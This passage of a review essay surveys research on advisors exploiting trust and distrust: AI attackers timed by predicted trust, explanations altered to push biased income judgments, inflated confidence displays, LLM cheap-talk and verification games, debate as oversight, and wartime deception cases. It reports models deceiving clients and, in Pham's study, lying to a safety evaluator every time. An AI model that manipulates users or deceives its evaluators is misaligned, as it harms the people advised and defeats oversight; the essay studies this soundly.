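Lu and colleagues also designed an attacker that estimates a person's trust from whether they accepted earlier recommendations, then decides whether the expected gain from another attack outweighs a set penalty for making it. They tested it only on simulated people. When the penalty was moderate, it did better than attacking every picture, no pictures, a random half or only the easy ones. In one test, the simulated people followed a model fitted to real participants' choices, and the attacker used the same type of model to predict them, so real people would probably be harder to predict.

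The attacker's score also counted every rejection of the AI's answer as a success, even when the answer was wrong, so it measures lost reliance rather than harm. The live experiment is evidence that an attacker can cause distrust, but only the simulation used predictions of a person's trust to decide when to attack. Neither tested whether an advisor could exploit somebody who already distrusted it.

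### Changing the explanation instead of the advice

Two members of the same group later used predictions to influence real people. In *Utilizing Human Behavior Modeling to Manipulate Explanations in AI-Assisted Decision Making*, Li and Yin (2024) trained a model on the choices of 272 people who had seen an AI's recommendations with explanations. The explanations were scores for how much each feature of a case, such as a person's age or occupation, had counted toward the recommendation. The model predicted people's decisions correctly 65% to 79% of the time, depending on the task.

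Li and Yin then recruited new participants and changed the explanations but not the AI's recommendations. In one task, people judged whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year, and the altered explanations were meant to push them towards "yes" for men and "no" for women. The altered explanations made decisions significantly more unfair than ordinary ones did, on at least one measure, in three of the four tasks. Participants rated the altered explanations as no less useful or trustworthy. When Li and Yin used the same method to help people, accuracy improved in three of the four tasks.

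So an AI can exploit predictable reactions even without changing what it recommends. But this model predicted how people in general would respond to a case, without tracking changes in any one person's trust.

Knowing something about the subject offers some protection against misleading explanations. Fan, Zhang and Yuan (2026), in *When AI Persuades*, showed 205 people 10 correct AI answers and 30 wrong ones with plausible explanations. When participants said they had judged an answer by its explanation, their average trust was 4.53 out of 7 for wrong answers and 4.59 for right ones. When they had relied on what they already knew, the averages were 4.47 and 5.76. The language model that wrote the explanations had no information about how far each participant trusted it.

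### Predicting that people will hold back

*Uncalibrated Models Can Improve Human-AI Collaboration* (Vodrahalli, Gerstenberg and Zou, 2022) is the closest test of exploiting distrust with real people. Its participants made too little use of good advice. They did tasks such as dating a painting or spotting sarcasm, reported their confidence, and could revise their answers after seeing advice. The "AI" advice was an average of other people's answers, but it was more accurate than the typical participant in all four tasks. For paintings, it was right 90% of the time, compared with 64% for unaided participants. Still, people changed their responses only about half the time.

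Vodrahalli and colleagues trained a model to predict whether a person would change their answer after receiving advice, and by how much. They used these predictions to decide how much to raise the confidence displayed with the advice, without changing the recommended answer. A biased advisor exaggerates in the same way to offset how much it expects people to discount its advice.

They tested the inflated figures on new participants, half of whom saw the original confidence levels instead. In two tasks with British participants, inflation raised final accuracy by 5.2 percentage points. The improvement was also statistically significant when they combined the British and American results. The benefit depended on good advice, because inflated confidence makes wrong answers more persuasive too. In their simulations, the gain was 3.1 percentage points when the advice was right 85% of the time,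 but 0.7 when it was right 75% of the time.

Vodrahalli and colleagues acknowledge that the inflated figures could mislead users. An AI with worse aims could use the same method to overcome people's reluctance to accept a harmful recommendation. But the participants may have been reluctant because they were confident in their own answers, rather than suspicious of the AI. They had been told that the advice was right about 80% of the time, and had not been warned that it might come from an enemy.

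People who expect hostility might treat a very confident recommendation as a warning sign, and a model trained on unsuspecting people could predict their reactions badly. Testing this would require participants who know that the AI may be working against them. In the trivia study, only the language models were warned of this, and they divided points in recorded games, where the AI couldn't react to their suspicion.

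## Language models as advisors and as judges of advice

Language models can play both the advisor and the decision maker in a live game, so a researcher can tell the advisor that the decision maker may distrust it and see whether its message changes. Only one of the experiments below comes close to this. The others measure honesty or persuasion, so they give only indirect evidence of how a model expects its reader to react.

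### Models that add their bias and stop there

Hasani Balyani and colleagues had eight models play the advisor in Crawford and Sobel's game, in which the advisor wants the decision maker to choose a number higher than the true number by a fixed bias, b. Each model saw the true number, between 0 and 1, along with b and both sides' payoffs, and sent one short message. Four of the models answer directly (GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and Llama 3.3 70B) and four reason step by step first (GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Kimi K3). Some prompts were neutral, some told the model to maximize its own payoff, and some told it that honest communication was important.

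The decision maker was a statistical program fitted to each model's own messages, so it learned to correct any regular exaggeration. To measure how informative the messages were, the researchers divided the scale into 20 equal parts and calculated

I(S; A) / H(S),

where S is the part containing the true number and A the part containing the decision maker's choice. H(S) is the uncertainty about S before the message, and I(S; A) is how much of that uncertainty the choice removes. Exact advice scores 1 and babbling scores 0. The averages below leave out Llama, which broke the required format in 16% of its messages.

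| Bias b | The models' messages | Most informative equilibrium |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.996 | 1.000 |
| 0.01 | 0.960 | 0.529 |
| 0.04 | 0.907 | 0.327 |
| 0.08 | 0.852 | 0.221 |
| 0.12 | 0.815 | 0.183 |

As the theory predicts, a larger bias made the messages less informative, but the messages still revealed far more than any equilibrium allows. The models mostly stated the true number plus their bias, such as 0.62 for a true number of 0.50 and a bias of 0.12. At a bias of 0.01, 99.5% of the messages were within 0.002 of the true number plus the bias. A third of those messages were responses to prompts that stressed honesty, so the models inflated their answers under those prompts too.

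An advisor that expects to be believed would do this, and a quarter of the students in Wang and colleagues' experiment did. An advisor that expected the decision maker to subtract 0.12 would have claimed 0.74. The models didn't raise their claims to offset a discount, but they had little reason to, because the prompts didn't specify whether the decision maker trusted the advisor. Researchers could test this directly by stating the discount in the prompt and checking whether the claims rose by the same amount.

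The models gained nothing by exaggerating, because the program subtracted the exaggeration. At a bias of 0.12, their median loss was 0.016, compared with 0.014 for an advisor that reveals everything and 0.050 in the most informative equilibrium.

The reasoning models could be strategically vague when the prompt gave the number of intervals in the equilibrium. They then named a correct interval in 20% to 99% of their messages, depending on the model and the bias, while the other four models almost never did. GPT-5.5 drew boundaries at 0.1803 and 0.5118, close to the theoretical values of 0.18 and 0.51. When the prompt gave an impossible number of intervals, Gemini 3.5 Flash sometimes ignored it and named an interval from the true equilibrium.

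But the hint raised the advisor's loss in 29 of 32 combinations of model and bias. Vagueness would help the advisor only if the decision maker reacted strategically, and this one just learned the pattern in the messages. Hasani Balyani and colleagues say that the experiment therefore doesn't show what the models would do when vagueness helps the advisor.

### When the decision maker can check some claims

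*Verification Required* (Mahmud, Bagdasarian and Zilberstein, 2026) introduces MixTalk, a game that falls between cheap talk and full proof. The advisor speaks for a job applicant, a patient making an insurance claim or someone selling a used car, and knows 12 or 24 facts about the case. The decision maker can check a few facts for a fee, though half of the facts can't be checked, and must then guess all of them. Its score is the accuracy of its guesses minus the fees. The advisor gains from flattering guesses on some facts and accurate guesses on others. Each claim it makes reduces its payoff, and it incurs a further penalty if a check proves the claim wrong.

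Five models played both roles, with 90 games for each pairing. The table shows their results as decision makers in the 12-fact version. The first two columns are shares of the whole set of facts, weighted by importance. Any difference between claim and guess counts as a rejection.

| Decision maker | Claims rejected | True claims rejected | Accuracy | Fees | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 0.56 | 0.22 | 0.83 | 0.28 | 0.56 |
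| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.42 | 0.11 | 0.84 | 0.33 | 0.52 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 0.49 | 0.12 | 0.86 | 0.38 | 0.48 |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 0.56 | 0.19 | 0.83 | 0.46 | 0.36 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 0.42 | 0.05 | 0.83 | 1.03 | −0.20 |

Mahmud and colleagues call the second column *paranoia*. GPT-5 mini was the most paranoid. About 39% of the claims it rejected were true, compared with 26% for Gemini. This lowered its accuracy somewhat, but it still had the best score because it paid for the fewest checks. It was also the most robust against its worst opponent. GPT-4.1 mini rejected the fewest true claims, but spent more on checking than its guesses were worth. In this game, indiscriminate checking reduced scores more than unwarranted suspicion did.

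As an advisor, Gemini left out about half the facts in the small version and three-quarters in the large one, which made decision makers more suspicious. They assumed worse values for the missing facts and doubted more of what it did say. This resembles the unraveling argument, but unraveling could only be partial here because some facts couldn't be checked and each claim cost something to make.

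To see how much checking mattered, the researchers changed the rules with Grok as the advisor and GPT-5 mini as the decision maker. When claims were free and nobody could check them, Grok invented and exaggerated much more, while GPT-5 mini became more paranoid and guessed worse. When GPT-5 mini could see the truth about any fact Grok mentioned, Grok almost stopped lying and left out unfavorable facts instead.

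Grok's messages therefore depended on what the decision maker could find out. They may also have depended on how much disbelief Grok expected, but the experiment can't separate the two, because removing the checks also removed the penalty for lying, which alone gave Grok a reason to lie more. Grok had information about the rules and the available checks, but not about how readily this decision maker believed claims it couldn't check.

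### An advisor who hears that the client knows her reputation

In *Scheming Ability in LLM-to-LLM Strategic Interactions*, Pham (2025) varied what the advisor knew about the client's suspicion. One model played Maya, a food blogger in Honolulu, and another played Alex, a tourist who wanted an authentic local meal. Maya could recommend Luau, which suited Alex, or Coco, an overpriced restaurant that paid her a 20% commission. GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Llama 3.3 70B each played Maya.

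In one condition, Maya had instructions to put commissions first and to lie or manipulate if Alex seemed doubtful. Most of the models then got him to choose Coco nearly every time, which shows that they could follow instructions to deceive. In the other condition, Maya had instructions to balance her business needs against her professional reputation. The prompt still included the commission, but she could decide what to recommend.

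Without the instruction to deceive, three of the four models recommended Coco in most games when Alex fully trusted Maya and the two had met before. Claude did so 85% of the time. Pham also ran a half-trust version, in which Maya's prompt added that Alex knew something of her past reputation, "both good and bad". In this version, GPT-4o, Gemini and Llama recommended Coco in at most half the games. Pham's published instructions for Alex are the same in both versions, so the change seems to come from what Maya expected of him.

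So the models probably gave more honest advice because they expected distrust. An advisor that cares about its reputation has good reason to be more honest with a wary client. But each model played only about 15 half-trust games, and the added sentence may have reminded Maya of her reputation as much as it warned her about Alex.

The study also couldn't have detected the kind of exploitation that makes inverting dangerous. Suppose Maya had recommended Luau, hoping that a suspicious Alex would choose Coco. Pham measured unprompted deception by how often Maya recommended Coco, so this would have counted as honest advice. Nothing in the results suggests this happened, but ruling it out would require a version of the study in which Alex reliably does the opposite of what Maya recommends and Maya knows it.

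In a second game, one model evaluated another for safety. The prompt told the model under evaluation that it was misaligned and let it choose whether to confess. A confession earned 5 points if the evaluator approved the model anyway and 0 if not. Hiding the problem earned 15 points if it worked and cost 10 if it failed. If p is the chance that the lie works, lying beats a confession that is certain to win approval only when

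15p − 10(1 − p) > 5,

which means that p must be above 60%.

All four models lied every time, and all except Llama fooled the evaluator every time. They lied even though their prompt warned that the evaluator might be suspicious. The evaluator's prompt also warned that the model might be "highly motivated to deceive you", but the warning didn't help. Pham calls this version unprompted because the prompt didn't tell the model to lie. But the prompt did describe the model as a skilled liar that puts its own deployment above human welfare, so the results are weak evidence about what models do without such a description.

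### One advisor who is wrong half the time

In the experiments so far, researchers mostly studied the advisor. Researchers have also studied how well a person or a weaker model judges advice from an advisor that may be arguing for the wrong answer. In the basic version, called *consultancy*, the experimenters pick one of two answers at random for a model to argue for. The judge asks the model questions and then decides between the answers. The advisor is wrong half the time, so α is 1/2. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) compares this to a user who has one model's answer and must decide whether to accept it.

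At α = 1/2, the recommendation alone doesn't help the judge, so any benefit must come from the advisor's arguments and its answers to the judge's questions. The usual comparison is *debate*, in which two models argue for opposite answers, so the judge knows exactly one of them is right.

Researchers have run both versions with different kinds of questions. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) used questions about science-fiction stories that only the advisors could read. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025) used factual claims about COVID-19, with judges who held either mainstream or sceptical views of the pandemic. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) used little-known scientific and technological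 developments such as mirror life, with 507 people across five experiments. The table gives the share of correct answers without and with advice.

| Experiment | Judges | One advisor | Two opposed advisors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Khan and colleagues | People | 60% → 78% | 60% → 88% |
| Khan and colleagues | Language models | 48% → 54% | 48% → 76% |
| Rahman and colleagues | People | 61.4% → 60.0% | 63.2% → 70.1% |
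| Carro and colleagues | People | 51.3% → 48.8% | 41.3% → 57.6% |
| Carro and colleagues | Claude Sonnet 4 | 84.4% → 76.6% | 85.3% → 78.9% |

A lone advisor helped only in the experiment with stories. There the advisors could quote the text, and a tool marked which quotations were genuine. Even an advisor arguing for the wrong answer therefore had to give the judge some real evidence or offer none, though it could still choose what to quote. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* reports that many errors in an earlier experiment with human judges arose because the advisor obscured the relevant evidence.

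Khan and colleagues also made their advisors more persuasive. An advisor wrote up to 16 versions of an argument, and another model picked the one most likely to convince a judge. With a lone advisor, this made judges less accurate, because it helped wrong arguments more than right ones. Judges became more accurate when two advisors argued opposite sides, because the one defending the truth gained more. This is a simple case of an advisor using a forecast of its reader, though the forecast was about judges in general and didn't include how suspicious any one of them was.

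### How people responded to the lone advisor

Rahman and colleagues report the results separately according to what the judge first believed and what the advisor argued.

| Judge's first answer | Advisor argued for | Sessions | Judge right afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | The same answer | 135 | 89.6% |
| Right | The other answer | 140 | 49.3% |
| Wrong | The same answer | 90 | 18.9% |
| Wrong | The other answer | 83 | 74.7% |

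The share of judges who agreed with the advisor rose from 62% to 84% when it was right and from 39% to 63% when it was wrong. Because the increases were about equal, the good and bad advice roughly canceled out. Half of the judges who began with the right answer gave it up when the advisor argued against it.

These figures also give a rough upper limit on inverting, or doing the opposite of what the advisor recommends. In 225 sessions, the advisor argued for what the judge already believed, and in about 31 of them, or one in seven, the judge then switched to the opposite answer. Those judges may have been inverting, but they may also have found the argument unconvincing or been unsure from the start. Judges abandoned an answer they shared with the advisor more often when it was wrong, and 17 of the 31 ended up right, which suggests that at least some of them were evaluating the argument.

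People with sceptical views of COVID-19 improved from 59.3% to 64.3% with a lone advisor, while those with mainstream views fell from 63.4% to about 56%. This doesn't show that distrust of AI protects people, because Rahman and colleagues chose the sceptics for their doubts about mainstream science rather than about AI, and the sceptics did even better with two advisors, at 69.0%.

### When the judge should have ignored the advice

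The gains from two opposed advisors in Carro and colleagues' experiment are uncertain. Accuracy rose by 16 percentage points in the group with two advisors, but that group had started well below the group with one. Afterwards the two groups were nine points apart, a gap that could be chance with fewer than a hundred people in each. Combining judgments helped more. When groups of people who had read the same debate voted, with votes weighted by confidence, the groups' accuracy rose from 45.8% to 65.3%. Discussing the question after the debate added nothing.

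Claude Sonnet 4 answered 84% of questions correctly on its own, but its accuracy fell by eight percentage points with a lone advisor. Two opposed advisors also seemed to lower its accuracy, though that drop could be due to chance. The effect of two advisors varied widely among other models. GPT-5.2 improved from 85% to 90%, while Gemma 3 4B, a much smaller model, fell from 72% to 48%, about the score expected from guessing.

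Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, had already found that the benefit depends on whether the advisors have information that the judge lacks. They had models judge other models' advice on nine sets of questions, including mathematics, logic and reading comprehension. On every set, judges did better with two opposed advisors than with one. Compared with having no advisor, two opposed advisors clearly helped only when they could read a text that the judge couldn't see. On the other questions, they gave weaker judges little or no advantage over answering alone.

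Kenton and colleagues point out that consultancy is an easy baseline to beat, because the lone advisor must argue for a random answer. Comparing debate only with consultancy therefore makes a second advisor look more useful than it is. A judge who ignores all advice is a harder baseline to beat, and the one that matters to a person deciding whether to listen at all.

### Advisors that choose what to argue for

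A model in ordinary use argues for the answer it chooses, so the chance that it is right depends on its ability and aims rather than on a coin toss. Kenton and colleagues also tested advisors that chose their own answers. Judges with one advisor were convinced as often when it chose the wrong answer as when it chose the right one. Adding a second model to argue the other side made judges slightly less accurate when the first model was right, but much better at rejecting its answer when it was wrong.

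In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) also let the second model, a critic, choose whether to agree with the first. The first model proposed a solution to a programming problem or a visual puzzle, and a weaker model judged whether the solution was correct after the critic had responded. Working alone, the proposers solved 60% to 74% of the problems. Their errors were not deliberate, so the experiment tests how a judge handles fallible rather than hostile advice.

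The critic improved the judge's decisions in three of the five pairings. In those three, judges endorsed wrong solutions 7 to 10 percentage points less often but rejected right ones about as often as before, so the gains came from more selective distrust. When a lone advisor defended its solution, judges agreed with it more often, whether or not it was right.

Removing the back-and-forth rebuttals made no measurable difference, so a single independent criticism gave nearly the whole benefit. *Confirmation bias* (2025) describes an earlier comparison that supports this, in which the strongest alternative to debate was to give the judge a separate argument for each side.

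In the two pairings that didn't improve, the critic was no better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones. The judges also checked the solutions much less often once a critic was added. They summarized the critic's objections when they could have tested them. If the critic's objection is that a program fails on a certain input, the judge can check by working through that input.

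## Wartime and intelligence cases of suspected deception

In the experiments, people who misjudged an advisor lost a few points or a chess game. Armies and intelligence services have had far more to lose, against opponents who spent years learning how to mislead them. Sometimes an adversary exploited their trust or distrust. In other cases, they rejected good information without any adversary having planned it.

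### Fortitude, 1944

Fortitude South was the Allied plan to make Germany expect the main invasion of France at the Pas de Calais instead of Normandy. Crawford based his game of believers and inverters on it, though he admits the real history was much more complex. The Allies sent many messages rather than one. The Liberation Trilogy's *A Bodyguard of Lies* describes an imaginary army group in south-east England under a real general, George Patton, with pastures full of dummy equipment and a stream of meaningless radio traffic.

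The British also controlled Germany's spies. The Federation of American Scientists' *Fortitude South* reports that the British are now believed to have caught or "turned" every German agent in Britain. The most successful double agent was Juan Pujol, codenamed Garbo, who invented a network of informants. A HistoryNet column puts their number at 27 and notes that the Germans paid for them. According to MI5's *Agent GARBO*, the Germans completely trusted this network by 1944.

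The Allies intercepted and decoded German messages, as English Heritage's *D-Day's Bodyguard* explains, so they could see how the enemy reacted to each planted story. Crawford's attacker, by contrast, has to estimate how many defenders will believe an announcement. If the Germans had started to assume the opposite of what Garbo reported, the British would have had a good chance of noticing and could have had him tell the truth.

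County Highway's *Operation Fortitude* (2024) recounts that Garbo wired a true warning in the early hours of June 6 that the invasion had begun, but his German handlers weren't listening. A true warning that arrives too late to be much use builds credibility while giving little away, and the enemy in Sobel's reputation model would have sent it too.

Garbo used that credibility within days of the landings, when he sent a 122-minute message arguing that Normandy was a diversion. Coldspur's *The Mystery of the Undetected Radios (Part 8)* quotes the historian Terry Crowdy, who thinks the length alone should have made the Germans suspicious. British agents in occupied Europe had orders to keep their transmissions under five minutes to avoid detection. The Germans seem not to have asked how Garbo could transmit for two hours.

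The Germans suspected that the Normandy landing itself was a feint. Putting an army ashore takes far more resources than announcing an attack, so the landing should have been a convincing signal. But a diversion that large made sense if a second army was waiting opposite Calais. The Allies exploited this suspicion, and they could do so only because the Germans trusted Garbo and believed that Patton's army group was real.

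Crawford acknowledges that the Germans may instead have inverted the Allied message "one too many times". The evidence about Garbo fits better with the Germans simply believing him. Field Marshal von Rundstedt, the German commander in the west, cited Garbo's reports in his accounts of meetings with the German high command.

It is less certain how much that belief harmed Germany. Another article on HistoryNet argues that the Germans already expected an attack at Calais, where the Channel is narrowest, so the Allies only had to reinforce that mistake. By contrast, WW2Days' *Operation Fortitude Deception Ready for Live Testing* states that by May 1944 Hitler and his high command considered Normandy the most likely target. On that account, the deception mattered mainly after the landing, when it gave the Germans a reason to hold back reinforcements. The historian Mary Kathryn Barbier argues in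 her book *D-Day Deception* that other factors contributed at least as much to the Allied victory, and that the invasion could have succeeded without Fortitude.

### Stalin's warnings, 1941

Germany took Stalin by surprise when it invaded the Soviet Union on June 22, 1941. By one count, he had received 87 separate, credible warnings, according to *What Stalin Knew* (Steury, 2006), a CIA historian's review of David Murphy's book of the same name.

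Some of the warnings came from Winston Churchill. Britain was at war with Germany and badly wanted the Soviet Union to join in, so Churchill had a motive to predict a German attack whether or not one was coming. Steury agrees that Stalin had no particular reason to trust him. Stalin could therefore defensibly give Churchill's warning little weight, but, as with Alexander's archaeologists, the motive was no reason to think an attack less likely than it had seemed before the warning.

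Stalin's own intelligence services, which had no such motive, also sent him warnings. He dismissed these as disinformation or as provocation, an attempt to drag him into war. Steury argues that once Stalin was convinced of a conspiracy to deceive him, he took any ambiguity in a report, or any hint of an ulterior motive, as confirmation.

Believing that many warnings come from a single conspiracy can lead someone to discount a great deal of evidence. Suppose each warning was only 10% more likely to reach Stalin if Germany was planning to attack than if it wasn't. Eighty-seven independent warnings would multiply the odds of an attack by 1.1⁸⁷, or about 4,000. If they all came from one British plot, they would count as a single warning and raise the odds by 10%. The real warnings were neither fully independent nor equally good, but Stalin needed only a few of the sources to be honest.

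Stalin also had reasons to doubt the warnings. The historian Kirill Anderson, interviewed for *Stalin ignores warnings of invasion*, points out that they gave different dates for the attack, so most of the dates had to be wrong. Soviet military intelligence described some of the warnings as British provocations. Steury adds that Murphy is too quick to count some events as warnings, such as German troop movements in July 1940 that may have been unrelated to an invasion.

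Germany worked to keep Stalin confused. Gateway to Russia's *Did Stalin know Germany was going to attack the USSR?* says the order to misinform the Soviets came on September 6, 1940. The cover story was that German troops had moved east to escape British bombing and to hide preparations for invading Britain. Murphy reprints two letters in which Hitler privately gave Stalin this explanation and promised on his honor as head of state not to attack. In a passage quoted in a HistoryNet review, Murphy calls the second letter, dated May 14, 1941, "the final masterpiece" of German disinformation. In the text Murphy prints, Hitler also asks Stalin not to react if disloyal German generals try to provoke a conflict.

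If the letters are genuine, they are the best evidence that Germany exploited Stalin's distrust as well as his trust. Stalin already feared that somebody would trick him into a war. After Hitler's request, he could interpret even shots fired by German troops as the work of generals acting against Hitler's wishes. Steury thinks the letters are hard to dismiss, but accepts that some will question their authenticity. Without them, the evidence that Germany exploited Stalin's distrust is weaker. Germany certainly benefited from his suspicion of Britain, but he needed little, if any, German encouragement to suspect Churchill.

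The case also shows that ignoring a suspect source protects a decision maker only if the adversary hasn't already influenced the beliefs she falls back on. In the earlier examples, a patient who ignores the AI relies on her own estimate, which the AI hasn't influenced. Stalin, however, fell back on his conviction that Hitler would not attack before dealing with Britain, and the German cover story supported that belief.

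Stalin caused much of the damage himself. To avoid provoking Germany, he let German aircraft fly reconnaissance deep into Soviet territory. He also taught his officials to report what agreed with his views. Ivan Proskurov, who headed military intelligence in 1939 and 1940, insisted on telling him the truth, and the regime shot him in October 1941. His successor, Filipp Golikov, suppressed or altered reports that contradicted Stalin's views, and prospered. Golikov had a much stronger reason to distort his reports than the experts in Ottaviani and Sørensen's model, who only want to look competent.

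### Yuri Nosenko and mirror reading

Before David Murphy wrote about Stalin, he ran the CIA's Soviet division from 1963 to 1968. During those years, the division wrongly treated a valuable defector as a Soviet trick. *The Monster Plot* (1976), an internal CIA review led by agency veteran John Hart, takes its name from critics' label for the theory behind this treatment.

In June 1962 Yuri Nosenko, an officer of the KGB, the Soviet security service, approached an American diplomat in Geneva and began passing information to the CIA. Six months earlier another KGB officer, Anatoliy Golitsyn, had defected. Golitsyn warned that the KGB was running a huge deception programme and would probably try to discredit him. A CIA psychological assessment had found that he had a "paranoid personality", but the agency treated this as a problem for his interviewers rather than a reason to doubt his theories.

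Tennent Bagley, the CIA officer who had met Nosenko in Geneva, had no such theory until James Angleton, the head of the Counterintelligence Staff, showed him the transcripts of Golitsyn's interviews. Within about a week of starting to read them, Bagley wrote that Nosenko might be part of a major deception. He showed Golitsyn some of Nosenko's information, disguised as an anonymous letter, and Golitsyn agreed that it looked like the operation he had predicted. Bagley pointed out that the source had done nothing to discredit Golitsyn, who then suggested other aims, including a kidnapping, so almost anything Nosenko did would have fit the theory.

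Bagley called his method *mirror reading*. Hart's team found no definition of it in thousands of pages, but thought it might originally have meant taking the reverse of whatever a defector said. Of the methods in these cases, it is the closest to a policy of inverting what a source says. The table gives some of the results.

| What Nosenko did | How the suspicious officers read it | What later inquiries found |
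|---|---|---|
| Helped to identify William Vassall, a KGB spy in the British Admiralty | The KGB gave Vassall up to make Nosenko look genuine | British intelligence credited Nosenko's information with clinching the identification |
| Said that surveillance of George Winters, a CIA officer in Moscow, led the KGB to the CIA's agent Pyotr Popov | Winters had betrayed Popov, and the story protected him | An investigation cleared Winters in 1964 |
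| Said that the KGB had recruited a code-machine mechanic at the US embassy in Moscow | He was hiding the identity of the real agent | The mechanic made a limited confession in 1965 that confirmed the main points |
| Joked "You are the barman" when Bagley served drinks | He knew his own secret code name, AEBARMAN | Hart cited it as an example of the prevailing suspicion |

Assuming that Nosenko's story about Winters was false left many other ways the KGB might have found Popov. Bagley decided that Winters was a traitor, partly because he already feared there was a Soviet spy inside the CIA. When the investigation cleared Winters, the officers dropped the case against him but kept the one against Nosenko. Golitsyn had originally given an account of Popov's capture similar to Nosenko's, but by then he had read the CIA's files on Popov and given a completely different one.

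Agreement between sources also stopped counting as confirmation. Nosenko suggested that the CIA recruit two of his friends, the Soviet diplomats Vladimir Suslov and Vasiliy Vakhrushev, and other reliable information suggested that both might be open to it. Bagley's division took this agreement as a further sign that the KGB was offering the two men as bait. Hart's team complains in the CIA review's chapter on the damage that no source could count as independent once all of them might be following the same Soviet plan. Stalin's theory of a conspiracy likewise kept him from treating agreement among the 87 warnings he received as confirmation.

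Nosenko defected in 1964, and the CIA began hostile interrogations that April. The Office of Security took over his case in 1967, and its head later wrote that the office had "changed a vegetable back into a human being". The CIA released Nosenko from custody in March 1969.

That office and the FBI reviewed the evidence in 1968. The FBI found no substantial basis for doubting Nosenko, and thought he knew too much about too many subjects to have learned it all in a KGB briefing. Angleton's staff never agreed. In 1969 they argued that accepting Nosenko meant repudiating Golitsyn, whom they called the only proven source on the KGB for the period. Hart sided with Nosenko in his review. Later defectors also vouched for Nosenko, according to a memo published by The Black Vault from the files of the board that later reviewed Kennedy assassination records.

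Parts of the dispute persist. Bagley restated his case in his book *Spy Wars*. The Washington Times (2007) praised its history of Soviet deception, but directed readers to a 1987 article by the CIA officer Richards Heuer as one of the best rebuttals. MuckRock's *CIA abandoned logic to clear Soviet defector Yuri Nosenko* attacks one of Nosenko's less plausible claims, that the KGB had taken no operational interest in Lee Harvey Oswald, President Kennedy's assassin, when Oswald tried to defect to the Soviet Union. MuckRock finds it hard to believe that the KGB would not even have questioned a former US Marine. John Schindler, a former counterintelligence official interviewed by The Washington Times (2023), calls Golitsyn a "fantasist" but says that Nosenko also lied.

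Those lies don't establish that the KGB sent Nosenko. Genuine defectors may exaggerate to seem important, and he blamed some false claims from 1962 on drink and nerves. His true reports don't prove he was genuine either, because a hostile service can give up real secrets to make an agent credible. The large amount he gave away, with no obvious Soviet gain in return, is better evidence that he was genuine.

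The CIA could have used many of Nosenko's leads without settling whether he was a genuine defector. The FBI could investigate whether a mechanic had worked for the KGB, whatever Nosenko's motives. Bagley himself suggested a similar approach to Vakhrushev in 1964, which was to take whatever the KGB was willing to sacrifice and sort "the good from the bad". Richard Helms, the senior official responsible for the case, replied that this had already been taking months with Nosenko.

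If Nosenko was genuine, as most of the evidence suggests, the CIA caused its own loss. Hart blamed Golitsyn's paranoia and the officers' readiness to believe him, not a Soviet plan to make the CIA suspicious. Bagley told him in 1968 that he and Murphy had been looking for an explanation of their failures against the Soviet Union and had found one in the theory of deception.

The result would still have pleased an enemy. Almost all the CIA's important human sources on Soviet strategy between 1949 and 1970 had volunteered, so a habit of treating volunteers as plants threatened its main supply of information. The KGB could have encouraged that habit with little effort by sending a few false volunteers and letting the CIA catch them. Hart's team wrote that "nobody knows" how many more agents and defectors the CIA might have gained by treating them better.

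### When suspicion is right

The CIA's officers had good reasons to be wary. The Soviets had placed Kim Philby and George Blake inside British intelligence. Heinz Felfe, another Soviet agent, rose to be deputy head of counterintelligence against the Soviets in West Germany's foreign intelligence service. Some CIA specialists believed that the Soviets had advanced his career by letting him expose genuine Soviet operations. Bagley and Murphy had worked in the division most affected by that case, and Hart thought the case had deeply influenced them. Someone who had learned from Felfe that an enemy may give away real secrets would naturally ask what purpose the Soviets might have for letting Nosenko reveal his.

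Fortitude is an even stronger case for suspicion. If every German spy in Britain was under British control, a German commander would have been right to ignore them all. He might still have expected the invasion at Calais, but Garbo could not have strengthened that belief. Even Stalin's doubts were partly sound, since a leader who mobilized for every predicted date would have responded to several false alarms.

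Cases where suspicion saved somebody are much harder to find, but this may be because they leave fewer records. Suppose intelligence services reject 100 doubtful sources and are right about 90 of them. Those 90 files close with little to report, because the services avoided the harm and may never learn what the sources were planning. The other ten may include a disaster like 1941, which people investigate for decades. Someone who read only about those ten would wrongly conclude that suspicion always fails. Accounts of famous deceptions have the opposite bias, toward success, because people write more about Garbo than about double agents whom the enemy ignored.

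The evidence about motives is weak as well. An intercepted message can show that the Germans accepted a story, but it seldom shows whether they would have given the same order without it. Steury doubts that historians will ever settle the argument about Stalin, because it is about what he believed rather than what he said or did. Murphy relied on collections of Soviet documents that Russian editors had selected.

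Many of the witnesses also had a stake in the answer. Bagley was defending his own judgment. Hart's team consisted of past and present CIA employees, and it barely covered the FBI's part in the case. The team found no sign that any one person had known all the facts about Nosenko between 1962 and 1976, so even the officers who decided how to treat him had seen only part of the evidence.
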